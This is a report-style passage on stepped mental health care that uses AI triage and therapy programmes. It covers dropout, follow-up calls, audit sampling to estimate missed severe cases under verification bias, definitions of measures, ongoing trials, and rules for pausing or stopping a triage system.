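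The frequency of contact may also matter. The Dutch patients met their therapist every two weeks, while English guided self-help often involves weekly contact. Kampman and colleagues cite a cohort study by Tiemens and colleagues in which less frequent sessions at the start predicted a chronic course, and they recommend one or two sessions a week. No trial here varied frequency alone, so infrequent contact is a reasonable guess about the cause, and it is easy to change.

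English services still have trouble keeping people in low-intensity treatment. The Hampshire service reports in *Adherence to Talking Therapies Evaluation* (Ali, Davies and colleagues, 2026) that patients attend about 65% of low-intensity appointments and 75% to 77% of high-intensity ones. Staff in Tower Hamlets, in London, told the evaluators that people are more likely to leave between assessment and treatment than during treatment. Some feel forgotten during the wait, and others misunderstand what therapy involves or have no time for it.

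Tower Hamlets now runs an hour-long online workshop for people waiting for counselling. Of those who attended, 54% completed treatment, compared with 46% of those who did not. But fewer than about half of the people booked on a workshop turn up, and those who do are probably more motivated, as the evaluators also point out.

### What extra human contact adds

An AI programme has no therapist to notice that someone is losing interest, unless the service assigns a person to do it. Online therapy had this problem long before generative AI. A 2012 meta-analysis by Derek Richards and Thomas Richardson, cited in the Canadian trial described next, found dropout of 74% from computer-based depression treatment with no support, 38% with administrative support and 28% with a therapist's support. Dropout fell most between no support and administrative support, which suggests that much of the benefit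 comes from having somebody who expects the person to turn up. These are averages from different studies, and the studies that offered more support may also have recruited different people.

Jagayat, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Incorporating a Stepped Care Approach Into Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression*, tested adding contact only for people who seemed to need it. They gave 56 people in Ontario a 13-week online CBT course, with a care provider who wrote to them each week about their homework. For 28 of them, the care team also decided after each session, from the fourth onwards, whether to add a personal message, a phone call, a video call or an appointment with a psychiatrist, based on depression scores, homework, progress towards a goal and use of the website. Twenty of the 28 received some extra contact, and for 15 of them the most intensive kind was a phone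 call.

In the first half of the course, 7 of the 28 people in this group left (25%), compared with 19 of 28 in the other group (68%). Even with so few people, a difference this large is unlikely to be chance, but it is much harder to say that the extra contact caused it.

Extra contact could not begin until the fifth session. Judging by the published means, people who left the comparison group had completed only about four sessions on average, so many of them probably left before the two groups received different treatment. Jagayat and colleagues suggest that the prospect of more help may have kept people going. That is possible, but the two small groups may also have differed from the start.

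The gap also narrowed by the end, when 15 people (54%) had completed the course with extra contact and 9 (32%) without it, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). Symptoms improved equally in both groups. Because of data collection errors and dropout, the main comparison of PHQ-9 scores seems to include only about 22 of the 56 people. The researchers also found no difference in symptoms in a further analysis that used the incomplete records.

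The trial is more useful as a source of practical rules than as proof that they work. When someone had not opened their messages, the care provider phoned, because another message would go unread too. That rule is worth copying. The team also added contact when the PHQ-9 score rose by more than 2 points, but this rule is not worth copying because a rise that small is well within the questionnaire's measurement error.

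A trial reported by the cancer news outlet Targeted Oncology (2026) gives a cleaner test because the researchers randomised people after their engagement had begun to fall. In an eight-week digital mental health programme, they randomly assigned everyone who had used the app on fewer than six days in the first week to human coaching or no coaching. Coached people used the app on 27.5 days over the rest of the programme, compared with 24.0 days for the others, but the number of app sessions did not differ significantly. So human coaching that starts in the second week can increase use a little, though using an app on more days does not amount to recovery.

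### Whether people stay with AI programmes

AI programmes may get more people to start than human coaches do. HealthDay's *AI diabetes prevention program yields similar results as human led program* reports a trial of 368 adults at risk of diabetes, in which 93.4% of people referred to an AI-led programme started it, compared with 82.7% of those referred to a human coach. If something similar held in mental health, an AI tier could reach some of the people who now leave between assessment and treatment. But changing one's diet is different from facing panic or low mood, and starting a programme is easier than staying in it.

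People who start low-intensity care do not always finish it. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, 17 people (39%) completed all the sessions of a purpose-built AI therapy app, while 38 (62%) completed all their assigned ChatGPT sessions. How ill people were at the start did not predict who finished, but older people were less likely to finish. Each extra year of age lowered the odds by about 5%, so under the same model a 50-year-old would have roughly a third of the odds of a 30-year-old.

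Answering a follow-up survey is often confused with staying in treatment. In the same trial, 64% of the therapy app group, 60% of the ChatGPT group and 65% of a comparison group answered the follow-up survey, although far fewer people in the therapy app group than in the ChatGPT group had completed their sessions. A developer who reports 64% "retention" may mean only that people answered a questionnaire, so a commissioner should ask how many were still using the product at the point where the service would review them.

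Heavy use does not guarantee better results either. *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* compared Limbic Care, a conversational therapy app, with a digital workbook over six weeks. People opened the app 2.4 times as often as the workbook and spent 3.8 times as long with it, but anxiety and depression fell by similar amounts in both groups. People who chose the app's guided conversations improved more, though they may already have been more motivated. The extra use still has some value for a stepping-up rule, because people who keep opening the app keep giving the service scores and messages to act on.

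The best-known result comes from the Therabot trial, which gave 210 people one month of treatment, according to *The Digital Mirror*. That length makes it less useful to a service that reviews people in week six, which needs to know who is still taking part two weeks after the trial's treatment ended. Trials also recruit volunteers and remind them to fill in forms. People who download an app on a bad evening haven't made that commitment, so services should expect to lose more of them, and sooner.

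### Leaving because one feels better

Some people leave because the treatment has worked, as with the five Dutch patients who stopped the workbook early in remission. Following up to move them into CBT would have wasted a therapist's time. They were five of the 40 people who dropped out of stepped care.

A larger study had similar results. *Internet-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Social Anxiety Disorder* followed 1,654 people who started a therapist-guided, seven-session online programme in Finland. Of these, 893 (54%) completed it. Social anxiety improved reliably in 679 people, including 516 (58%) of the completers. The other 163 were 21% of the 761 who left before the end. Among those who left, people who did so sooner had worse results.

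These figures probably understate recovery among leavers, because the last score of someone who stops in week two comes before most people improve. Both studies still suggest that a service that assumes leavers are well will usually be wrong.

The pattern of scores gives a first indication of why someone stopped. Someone who stops after PHQ-9 scores of 15, 12, 8 and 7 may well have got what they wanted, while someone who stops after 15, 15 and 16 almost certainly has not. A single low score is weaker evidence because of the questionnaire's measurement error. The programme can therefore ask anyone who seems to be finishing to complete one more PHQ-9 and GAD-7. It can ask again a month later, since Kampman and colleagues point to research on relapse after low-intensity treatment.

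It also helps to ask people why they are stopping, as long as nobody relies on the answer alone. People may say "I'm feeling much better, thanks" just to end the conversation politely, even to software. If someone says this but their last score was 17, a practitioner should ring them. If they say the lessons felt pointless, that can help the practitioner decide what to offer next.

### When a missed check-in should bring in a human

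A user may miss a weekly questionnaire because of a holiday, a flat phone battery, recovery or a crisis. The service can't tell which from the missed questionnaire alone, but it has a record of what came before. The table sets out a possible policy for an AI programme in which each user has a named practitioner. The times are illustrative, and no trial has tested them.

| What the service last knew | Response to a missed weekly check-in |
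|---|---|
| Any sign of danger in the past month | The practitioner rings the same day. If nobody answers, the duty clinician follows the service's protocol for people at risk whom staff cannot reach. |
| PHQ-9 of 20 or more, or a rise of 6 points since the start | The practitioner rings the next working day. |
| Has not finished the first lesson | The practitioner rings within two working days and asks whether the programme is what the person expected. |
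| Above the threshold on either questionnaire, or below both only once | The programme sends one reminder. If no score arrives within three days, the practitioner rings. |
| Below both thresholds at the last two check-ins | The programme asks whether the person wants to finish. If they do not reply within two weeks, the practitioner rings once. |

Calling users who go silent takes little time compared with treating them. If 400 of 1,000 users go silent at some point, and calling each one takes a practitioner 15 minutes including unanswered attempts, the total is 100 hours, or 6 minutes for every person who started. Guided self-help takes about three hours per person. The calls would be worth making even if they brought back only a small share of the people who had left unwell.

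The options the practitioner offers matter more than the reminder. A call that only asks the person to log in again repeats the offer they have just turned down. The practitioner can instead take a score over the phone and let the person choose whether to carry on, try another kind of low-intensity help, see a therapist, or stop. Someone who left in week three with a score of 16 has tried the low-intensity tier, even though they did not complete it, and making them finish it before they can see a therapist is likely to make them drop out again.

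If people who leave the programme get a call about therapy while those who persevere wait until week six, the service rewards giving up. Therapist places are also scarce, and some people who abandon self-help will abandon CBT too, as eight of the 26 did in the Dutch trial's second step. The service can largely address these concerns by applying the same test to both groups. A leaver with a score of 16 joins the same queue as someone who reaches the review with that score, and the practitioner tells them how long the queue is.

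People are also entitled to leave, and some will find repeated calls intrusive. The simplest answer is to ask each person at the start how the service should reach them if they go quiet and whether it may contact anyone else. If two calls go unanswered and nothing suggests danger, the practitioner can write once more. The letter should give the person's last score in plain words, name the practitioner, include a direct number, and say that the person can be assessed for high-intensity treatment without finishing the programme. The record should read "left while unwell" or "left, outcome unknown", and the service should keep the referral open for a few months so that anyone who rings back does not have to start again.

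## Measuring missed cases, stepping up and dropout in deployment

A service that uses AI triage can count unnecessary referrals from its ordinary records, because a clinician assesses everyone the system escalates. Nobody assesses the people who stay at the low-intensity tier, so the service learns of a missed severe case only if the person complains, comes back or ends up in hospital.

This gap is central to a dispute over automated triage at Kaiser, an American health provider. In 2026 a clinician told News From The States that she sometimes hears from patients whom nobody had contacted, or who were in group classes when they needed more. She can only know about the patients who reached her. A union has asked regulators to order Kaiser to stop, according to Becker's *Kaiser faces complaint over automated behavioral health triage system* (2026), and Kaiser disputes the complaint. Patients'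 stories and the company's denial can't show how often the system misses someone.

### Verification bias

Verification bias arises when people with a positive test result are more likely to get the full check than people with a negative one. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer. The scan looks abnormal in 100, and 75 of them have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. It looks normal in the other 400, and only 40 of them have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5.

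Among the people who had biopsies, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But the 40 biopsied people with normal scans represent 400, so their 5 cancers represent about 50. The 75 with abnormal scans represent 100, so their 50 cancers represent about 67. The corrected sensitivity is 67 out of 117, or 57%.

Real programmes show the same drop. *Operational performance of the 2023 World Heart Federation screening criteria* (Rwebembera, Spaziani and colleagues, 2026) reports on a programme in northern Uganda in which nurses used handheld ultrasound to screen 11,198 schoolchildren for rheumatic heart disease. All 522 children who screened positive and a random sample of 3,301 who screened negative then had full heart scans. The nurses had picked up 98 of the 122 confirmed cases, or 80%, but the estimate fell to 60% once the researchers allowed for the 7,000 or so children without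 a full scan. When planning the study, they had assumed 92%, their minimum acceptable figure. The missed children mostly had early disease and none had advanced disease, so an audit should record how ill the missed people are as well as how many there are.

An AI triage system with no audit has the most extreme form of this bias. Its records include only the severe cases it escalated, so its sensitivity appears to be 100% however many people it misses.

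### An audit of 400 people

The remedy is an audit sample, in which clinicians fully assess a random sample of the people the system did not escalate. At its strict threshold, the service with 10,000 first contacts a month escalates 1,350 people, and clinicians find 400 severe cases among them. Clinicians also assess a random 400 of the 8,650 people who were not escalated, and find 5 severe cases.

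Five in 400 is 1.25%, and 1.25% of 8,650 is about 108 missed severe cases. The sensitivity is therefore 400 caught cases out of 508, or 79%. Because this estimate is based on only five cases, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 35 to 250 missed cases, which puts the sensitivity between 62% and 92%.

| Severe cases among the 400 | Estimated number missed (95% interval) | Sensitivity (95% interval) |
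|---|---|---|
| 2 | 43 (5 to 155) | 90% (72% to 99%) |
| 5 | 108 (35 to 250) | 79% (62% to 92%) |
| 10 | 216 (104 to 393) | 65% (50% to 79%) |

Cronin and Vickers warn that one or two people can change estimates like these substantially. They cite a study of a cervical cancer test in 435 women that reported 100% sensitivity after correction, because none of the women who tested negative and had the full examination had the disease. If one of them had, the figure would have fallen to 70%.

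An audit of 400 people could find no missed cases even if the system misses some. If the true rate of missed cases were 0.75%, this would happen about 5% of the time. The usual shortcut, the rule of three, divides 3 by the number of people checked to get the highest plausible rate. Here 3/400 is 0.75%, or 65 people a month, so the service could say that its sensitivity was probably at least 86%. An audit of only 100 people would find no missed cases about a third of the time even if the service missed 100 people a month.

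The estimate becomes more precise as monthly audits accumulate. If three audits find 15 severe cases among 1,200 people, the estimate is still 108 missed a month, but the interval narrows to about 60 to 180. At 40 minutes each, the 400 audit assessments take 267 clinician hours a month. The service can do 2,000 assessments a month, and referrals and the audit together use 1,750, leaving 250 free.

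The audit also has to be a fair test:

- Clinicians should give audited people the same assessment as everyone else. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* explains that when two groups get different checks, the resulting error can go in either direction. A ten-minute call to audited people would probably miss some severe cases that a full assessment would find.
- Clinicians should not know whether the system escalated the person. The service can mix audit appointments with ordinary ones and withhold the triage report until the clinician has recorded a judgement.
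- A second clinician should check every severe case in the audit. If clinicians wrongly label 1% of people as severe, an audit of 400 will produce about four false cases, nearly as many as the real ones.
- The service should not replace people who don't answer with people who do. Suppose clinicians reach only 300 of the 400 and find 5 severe cases. If the other 100 are like those 300, the system misses about 144 people a month. If they are three times as likely to be severe, it misses about 216. The report should give both figures.

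### Sampling more heavily near the threshold

People who score just below the threshold are more likely to be severe cases than people with very low scores, so a service can audit a larger share of them. In the example, 2,925 of the 8,650 people score between the strict and cautious thresholds, and the other 5,725 score below both. Suppose clinicians assess 200 people from each group and find 5 severe cases in the upper group and 1 in the lower.

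Each group needs its own calculation, because the audit covered a larger share of the upper group. A rate of five in 200 gives 73 missed cases among the 2,925, and one in 200 gives 29 among the 5,725, for a total of 102. Treating the 400 as a single sample would give 130. *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) describes a more general method that weights each person according to how likely they were to get the full check.

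Sampling 200 people from each group makes the margin of error only about a tenth narrower than a simple random sample of 400 would. Sampling 300 from the upper group and 100 from the lower gives no gain in precision, because one severe case in the lower group would then represent 57 people. Sampling near the threshold is more useful for showing where the missed people are. If most are just below the threshold, lowering it will find them. If they have very low scores, the system is probably not collecting the facts that matter, and a new question would help more. Weilnhammer and colleagues' chatbots were highly confident about every emergency they missed, so a service should never leave the lowest scores out of its audit.

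### Treating the people an audit finds

Anyone the audit identifies as a severe case should get the same response, on the same timetable, as someone the system escalated. The audit therefore has to take place within days of first contact, while the assessment can still help. When people refer themselves, the service should tell them that a clinician may ring a few of them at random, so that a call does not alarm them.

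Five severe cases among the 400 people audited also imply about 103 more among the 8,250 who weren't. The service doesn't know who they are, but it can look for what the five had in common. If three of them had barely slept for a week and the system never asked about sleep, it can ask everyone about it at the next weekly check-in and call those with worrying answers.

### Defining the measures

Services can report the same measure but define it differently, as they do with published step-up rates. The table gives one set of definitions. Its time windows are illustrative, except for the week-six review, which follows the earlier examples.

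| Measure | Numerator | Denominator | Time window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed severe cases | Severe cases the system did not escalate, estimated from the audit sample | All severe cases, both escalated and missed | Audit assessment within two weeks of first contact |
| Time to a human | People who spoke with a clinician or practitioner within the limit for their escalation rule | Everyone who met a rule, including people nobody reached | Starts with the message that met the rule |
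| Completed handovers | People whom a named clinician accepted and spoke to | Everyone whom the system or a practitioner escalated | Four weeks from the decision |
| Dropout before first review | People who left without agreeing this with the service | Everyone who started at the low-intensity tier | Six weeks from the start |
| Step-up rate | People who attended a high-intensity session | Everyone who started at the low-intensity tier | Twelve months from the start |
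| Later crisis contacts | People who had a mental health emergency visit or crisis team referral, or who died by suicide | Everyone who made a first contact, with separate figures for people the system did and did not escalate | 90 days from first contact |

A service can reduce its missed severe cases to zero by escalating everyone, so the figure means little without the number of unnecessary referrals and the wait they cause. A service can also lower the figure by auditing only people who are easy to reach or by narrowing its definition of a severe case.

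Time to a human looks better if the clock starts when staff open the alert, or if a voicemail counts as contact. Leaving out people nobody reached makes it look better still. If staff ring 100 people and speak to 90 of them within two hours, the average for those 90 is under two hours, but the ten who never answered may be the ones in most danger. The definition above counts those ten as failures. Time to a human should appear next to completed handovers, since a quick call from a practitioner does not help much if no clinician then takes the person on.

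A service can lose many people between offering care and starting it. Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed Screening and Treatment for Anxiety and Depression (STAND), a stepped programme for students. In its first trial, 4,845 students completed the screening, 3,580 were offered care and 516 (14% of those offered) started it, according to *Anxiety and depression in emerging adults*. The remaining 86% is not a failure rate, because some students may only have been curious about their scores. But a dropout rate based on the 516 would leave out the 3,064 who never started, so a service should report that group separately.

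A service can lower its reported dropout rate by counting only people who attend a second session, or by recording people who leave as having agreed to finish. It can also lower the rate by moving people up very early, before they have time to leave. Services should therefore report dropout together with the step-up rate and the number of people whose last score was still above the threshold for a likely case. *A Novel and Integrated Digitally Supported System of Care* (2023), which reports the same STAND trial, notes that stepped care typically moves up only people who stay engaged.

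The time window can distort the step-up rate too. The man in the earlier example has his review six weeks after starting self-help and then waits 25 weeks for CBT. Under a six-month window he would count as never having stepped up, and a service with a long queue would appear to have few people who needed therapy.

Later crisis contacts are the hardest measure to interpret. Escalated people will have more of them because they were more ill to begin with, so comparing them with people who were not escalated does not show whether escalation works. A low count may only mean that nobody checked the hospital records. Among the 516 students in STAND, staff recorded no suicides and knew of two emergency visits and one hospital admission, but students could have gone to a hospital that did not tell the researchers. By the rule of three, no suicides among 516 people is compatible with a rate as high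 as 0.6%, so it can't show that the programme prevents suicide. Crisis contacts are more useful as cases to review. Whenever someone the system did not escalate has one, a clinician should read what that person told the system and what it asked.

### Results for each language, age and ethnic group

An overall sensitivity figure can hide much worse performance in one group. Suppose 450 of the 500 severe cases are people who used the system in English, and it escalates 378 of them (84%). The other 50 used another language, and it escalates 22 of them (44%). The overall sensitivity is still 80%.

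A simple random audit would rarely reveal this. If a tenth of contacts are in other languages, an audit of 400 includes about 40 of them. Even if none of those 40 is a severe case, a rate of 7.5% remains plausible. That would mean 65 missed people a month, more than all the severe cases in the group. For a useful estimate, the service could audit 300 contacts in other languages over three months, using clinicians who speak the language or work with an interpreter, and weight the results to reflect the group's share of all contacts. Smaller services can pool their results if they use the same definitions.

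Commissioners should require every measure in the table for each language, age band and ethnic group, along with the number of people it is based on. Groups may differ in more than missed cases. Wen, Wolitzky-Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *A randomized controlled trial on using predictive algorithm*, note that uptake of care and engagement with it are particularly low in Latino populations, so a system could escalate people correctly and still lose them afterwards. Where a group is too small for a reliable estimate, the report should say so and give the interval, because readers can easily mistake a blank cell for a good result.

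### Comparing two thresholds fairly

To test whether its cautious threshold works better than its strict one, a service can run both at the same time, with half of the teams randomly assigned to each, separate waiting lists, and the same audit in both groups. This is more reliable than switching in January and comparing the results with the previous autumn, because staffing, demand and the season would have changed too.

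Suppose each group has 10,000 contacts a month and an audit of 400. The strict threshold actually misses 100 people a month and the cautious one misses 25. By a rough calculation, random variation could easily hide this difference in one month, but four months of audits would give about an 85% chance of detecting it. The comparison would need to run longer if the teams differ a lot.

A service with too few teams can randomise periods instead, for example by drawing lots for which threshold it uses each month. This works badly when the thresholds produce very different workloads. A month at the cautious threshold sends 4,275 people to clinicians who can see 2,000, so people who arrive in the next month wait longer whichever threshold is in use. Randomising periods suits smaller changes better, such as a new wording for one question. Live tests of this general kind can be quick when they measure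 waits. In a 13-week field trial at the Mayo Clinic, a rule for routing emergency patients shortened their stays, according to INFORMS's *Simple Triage Protocol Cuts ER Wait Times Without Adding Beds or Staff* (2026). Missed severe cases are much rarer than waits, so a test that counts them takes longer.

The audit sample can also serve as an experiment. The choice between the two thresholds affects only people whose scores lie between them, and the audit already gives a random 200 of those people a full assessment each month. The service can compare their PHQ-9 scores six months later with those of similar people it did not audit. However, only about 1 in 39 of these people is a severe case. If an assessment improved the severe cases' scores by 5 points and did nothing for the rest, the average would change by 0.13 points. Detecting that change would require auditing more than 16,000 people,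 which a national programme could manage but a single service could not.

A service can also compare people who score just above a cut-off with people who score just below it. The two groups are nearly alike but get different care, so a difference in their later results probably comes from the care. For the same reason as before, the effect at the first-contact threshold would be too small to detect, but the method suits the six-week review. Under the earlier example rule, someone who scores 13 is offered high-intensity treatment, while someone who scores 12 gets a discussion. A service could compare the two groups a year after their reviews, counting everyone, including people who turned down the offer.

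The comparison fails if staff can influence which side of the cut-off a patient falls on. A practitioner who thinks a patient needs therapy might nudge a score of 12 up to 13, and an unusually large number of 13s would suggest this. The comparison also fails if another rule starts at the same score, because nobody could tell which rule caused the difference. And it shows the effect of treatment only for people close to the cut-off, not for those who score 20.

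Trials rarely test these decisions separately. *Statistical design and analysis in trials of proportionate interventions* (Candlish, Teare and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 44 trials of care that adjusts to each person's progress, most of them stepped care, and found that only one explicitly evaluated the individual stages. Researchers could test a stepping-up rule by randomising people who had not improved by week six a second time, either to move up immediately or to stay for three more weeks with a changed plan.

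### Two trials that are still running

StratCare 2 and STAND are useful models for comparing triage rules, though neither has yet reported its main results.

| | StratCare 2 | STAND |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,252 NHS Talking Therapies patients with a PHQ-9 of 10 or more | 1,000 community college students in Los Angeles |
| Comparison | Algorithm's recommendation against usual stepped care | Algorithm that uses many factors against a rule based on symptom severity |
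| What the researchers randomise | Therapy teams | Individual students |
| Main outcome | PHQ-9 score at 12 months | Symptoms, daily functioning and use of treatment, first compared at 8 weeks |
| Follow-up | 18 months | 40 weeks |
| Latest status | Recruiting in August 2026 | Recruiting in May 2026 |

Jaime Delgadillo, who led the main trial, also leads its follow-up, StratCare 2. TrialX's *StratCare Trial 2*, a copy of the registry entry, describes several changes that address the main trial's weaknesses. The researchers randomise whole teams in 16 services, so that clinicians in the comparison group are less likely to learn how the algorithm makes its decisions. They measure depression at a fixed time after people join, instead of at the last session. The app also records previous treatment, which the earlier forecast did not use. Clinicians and patients can still reject a recommendation,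 but the clinician must record why.

The team will also download routine records for everyone who attends the participating services, going back two years, to check whether the volunteers' results apply to other patients. The study's early phase has preset criteria for stopping or continuing. Any service that tests a threshold could copy both features.

Like the main trial, StratCare 2 cannot separate the effect of better matching from the effect of more therapy, or show how well software finds people in danger. It is publicly funded, according to the University of Sheffield's *StratCare-2* page, but the tool's developers are also testing it.

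The Health Research Authority's record for *StratCare Trial 2* lists a favourable ethics opinion in September 2024 and a planned length of just under two years and nine months. Someone who joined in August 2026 will reach the 12-month point in August 2027, so the main result is unlikely before late 2027. A smaller pilot, *TherapyMatch-D* (2026), is testing another treatment-selection model in Talking Therapies services.

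STAND has three levels of care: an online wellness programme, online CBT with a coach, and therapy with a clinician. Under the severity rule, students with severe depression or a risk of suicide go to a clinician, those with mild to moderate depression or any level of anxiety get online CBT with a coach, and the rest get the wellness programme. The algorithm also uses information on housing, discrimination, childhood adversity, sleep, previous treatment and what the student wants.

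Each year the two groups have the same number of places at each level: 10 in the wellness programme, 60 in coached CBT and 30 with a clinician. If the algorithm's group does better, it can't be because the algorithm gave out more places with clinicians. StratCare 2 lacks this control. Students and staff also do not know which rule placed each student, which makes the comparison fairer.

Results after week 8 are harder to interpret because, from the trial's second year, the algorithm reconsiders each student's level of care every four weeks from week 8, while the severity rule does so only at week 16. If students in the algorithm's group do better after week 8, it will be unclear whether the algorithm made better choices or just reviewed their care more often. Results up to week 8 do not have this problem, but one part of Wen and colleagues' protocol leaves out students who stop answering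 questionnaires before then, while another plans an analysis of everyone. A service choosing between triage rules should look for the analysis of everyone.

The researchers can pay each student up to $275 for completing questionnaires, so they will probably have fuller data than an ordinary service would. TrialX's *S.T.A.N.D. Alacrity Center Signature Project* also describes two smaller randomised studies that began inside the trial in 2025, one on encouraging students to start care and the other on preventing suicide.

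The protocol counts "treatment failures", students whose condition becomes too serious for their level of care, so the researchers can compare how soon this happens under each rule. Services can use this measure without running a trial, and it captures harm that an average symptom score hides.

### What a consumer chatbot company can measure

A company that runs a chatbot has every message but seldom knows what happens to the user afterwards. It can still search those messages for missed cases, as *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) shows. The study used 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot from Slingshot AI, which employs four of the six researchers. The users had agreed to share their data. An AI judge checked each conversation four times for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and clinicians reviewed conversations that it flagged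 but Ash's own safety classifier had missed.

Clinicians confirmed 80 such conversations. The chatbot had still given the user crisis contacts in all but three, which were all about self-harm. These numbers depend on the judge, so the researchers also gave clinicians 600 random conversations without showing them what the judge or the classifier had decided. Six of the 600 contained suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the chatbot had offered crisis contacts in all six.

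The researchers conclude that the true failure rate is probably below 0.5% of all conversations. But only 1% of the conversations contained any risk, so a failure rate of 0.5% would mean that the chatbot failed in half of those. Six successes out of six are compatible with a true success rate as low as 54%. The audit is good evidence that failures are uncommon across all conversations, but weak evidence about how the chatbot treats people at risk.

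A clinical service can find out much more, because it can ring the person.

| Question | NHS service where a clinician assesses everyone | Consumer chatbot company |
|---|---|---|
| Did the software respond to signs of danger? | Yes, from the messages | Yes, from the messages |
| Did the person need a human expert? | Yes, at the assessment | Only if the user agrees to an assessment |
| Did the person reach a human? | Yes, from staff records | Only if the user says so, or uses a service the company runs |
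| Did a crisis follow? | Yes, if the service links its records to hospital data | Rarely |
| Why did the person stop? | Often, if a practitioner rings | Usually unknown |

The company could narrow the gap by inviting a random sample of users to a free assessment by an independent clinician, asking everyone who saw a crisis contact whether they got through, and asking for permission to check health records. Many users would refuse, and they might be the most unwell, so the company would have to publish how many refused.

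Researchers who work only from de-identified conversations also can't help the people whose missed cases they find. A company that audits live conversations can help them, and should have a clinician ready to contact users before the audit starts.

### When to lower the threshold or stop the system

The STAND protocol requires researchers to report serious events, such as a hospital admission, within 48 hours and to discuss with an independent safety board within a week whether to change the protocol. Its rule for stopping early is weaker. Recruitment stops if the two groups differ by more than about 0.8 standard deviations, or by much more than the expected 0.26. One group could do noticeably worse for years without the difference reaching 0.8. A service should act on weaker evidence when that evidence points to harm.

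A service should not react to every bad month. In the example service, a monthly audit of 400 cases should find about 4.6 severe ones when the system works as designed, and would find ten or more by chance about once in 50 months. If the number of missed cases doubled, an audit would find ten or more in nearly half of months, and the chance of this happening at least once in three months would be about 83%. Ten is therefore a reasonable trigger for this service, but a service with a different audit would need to work out its own.

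Clinicians can see 2,000 of the 10,000 people who make contact each month, so switching off all triage would leave 8,000 waiting in no useful order. Where it is safe, the rules below therefore switch off only the part that has failed. The response times are illustrative.

**Changing or stopping the triage system**

1. The clinical lead can stop the system at any time without asking the company that makes it. Restarting it takes the agreement of the clinical lead and the commissioner, and a written reason.
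2. *Missed danger.* Staff send test messages about an overdose, a suicide plan and a person who has stopped eating every day. If the system fails to alert the duty clinician to any of them, or to a real message of this kind, the clinical lead stops it the same day. Clinicians then read every message that it has handled since the last successful test.
3. *Serious event.* If someone the system did not escalate dies by suicide, attempts suicide or has an emergency admission within 90 days, a clinician from outside the team starts a review within 48 hours. The clinical lead and the commissioner meet within a week to decide whether to change the system.
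4. *Too many missed cases.* If a monthly audit of 400 finds ten or more severe cases, the service acts within a week. If most of them scored just below the threshold, it lowers the threshold. If they scored far below it, the service stops using the score until it has found out what the system failed to ask.
5. *One group does worse.* If the audit shows clearly lower sensitivity for a language, age or ethnic group, a practitioner rings everyone in that group until the service has fixed the problem and audited the group again.
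6. *Slow response.* If the duty clinician joins fewer than 95% of danger conversations within five minutes in any week, the service manager adds staff or closes the system to new referrals.
7. *Lost handovers.* If more than one in ten escalated people have not spoken to the clinician who is taking them on within four weeks, the service stops adding referrals by lowering the threshold and finds more clinician time first. The rules about danger stay in force.
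8. *New software.* A new model, prompt or persona counts as a new system. The old version keeps making the decisions for a month while the new one processes the same messages, and clinicians ring anyone whom only the new one would escalate. The audit doubles in size for the first three months after the change.
9. *Raising the threshold.* Nobody raises it only because staff are busy. Clinicians first audit at least 300 people in the band that the system would no longer escalate, and the panel that set the threshold decides whether to accept the extra missed cases.
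10. *While the score is off.* The system keeps asking the fixed questions about danger, psychosis and trauma and keeps alerting staff. Practitioners ring everyone else in order of arrival, and each person gets an honest estimate of the wait.
11. *While the whole system is off.* A staffed phone line takes new referrals, and the website shows emergency numbers. Practitioners contact everyone who was partway through a referral when it stopped.
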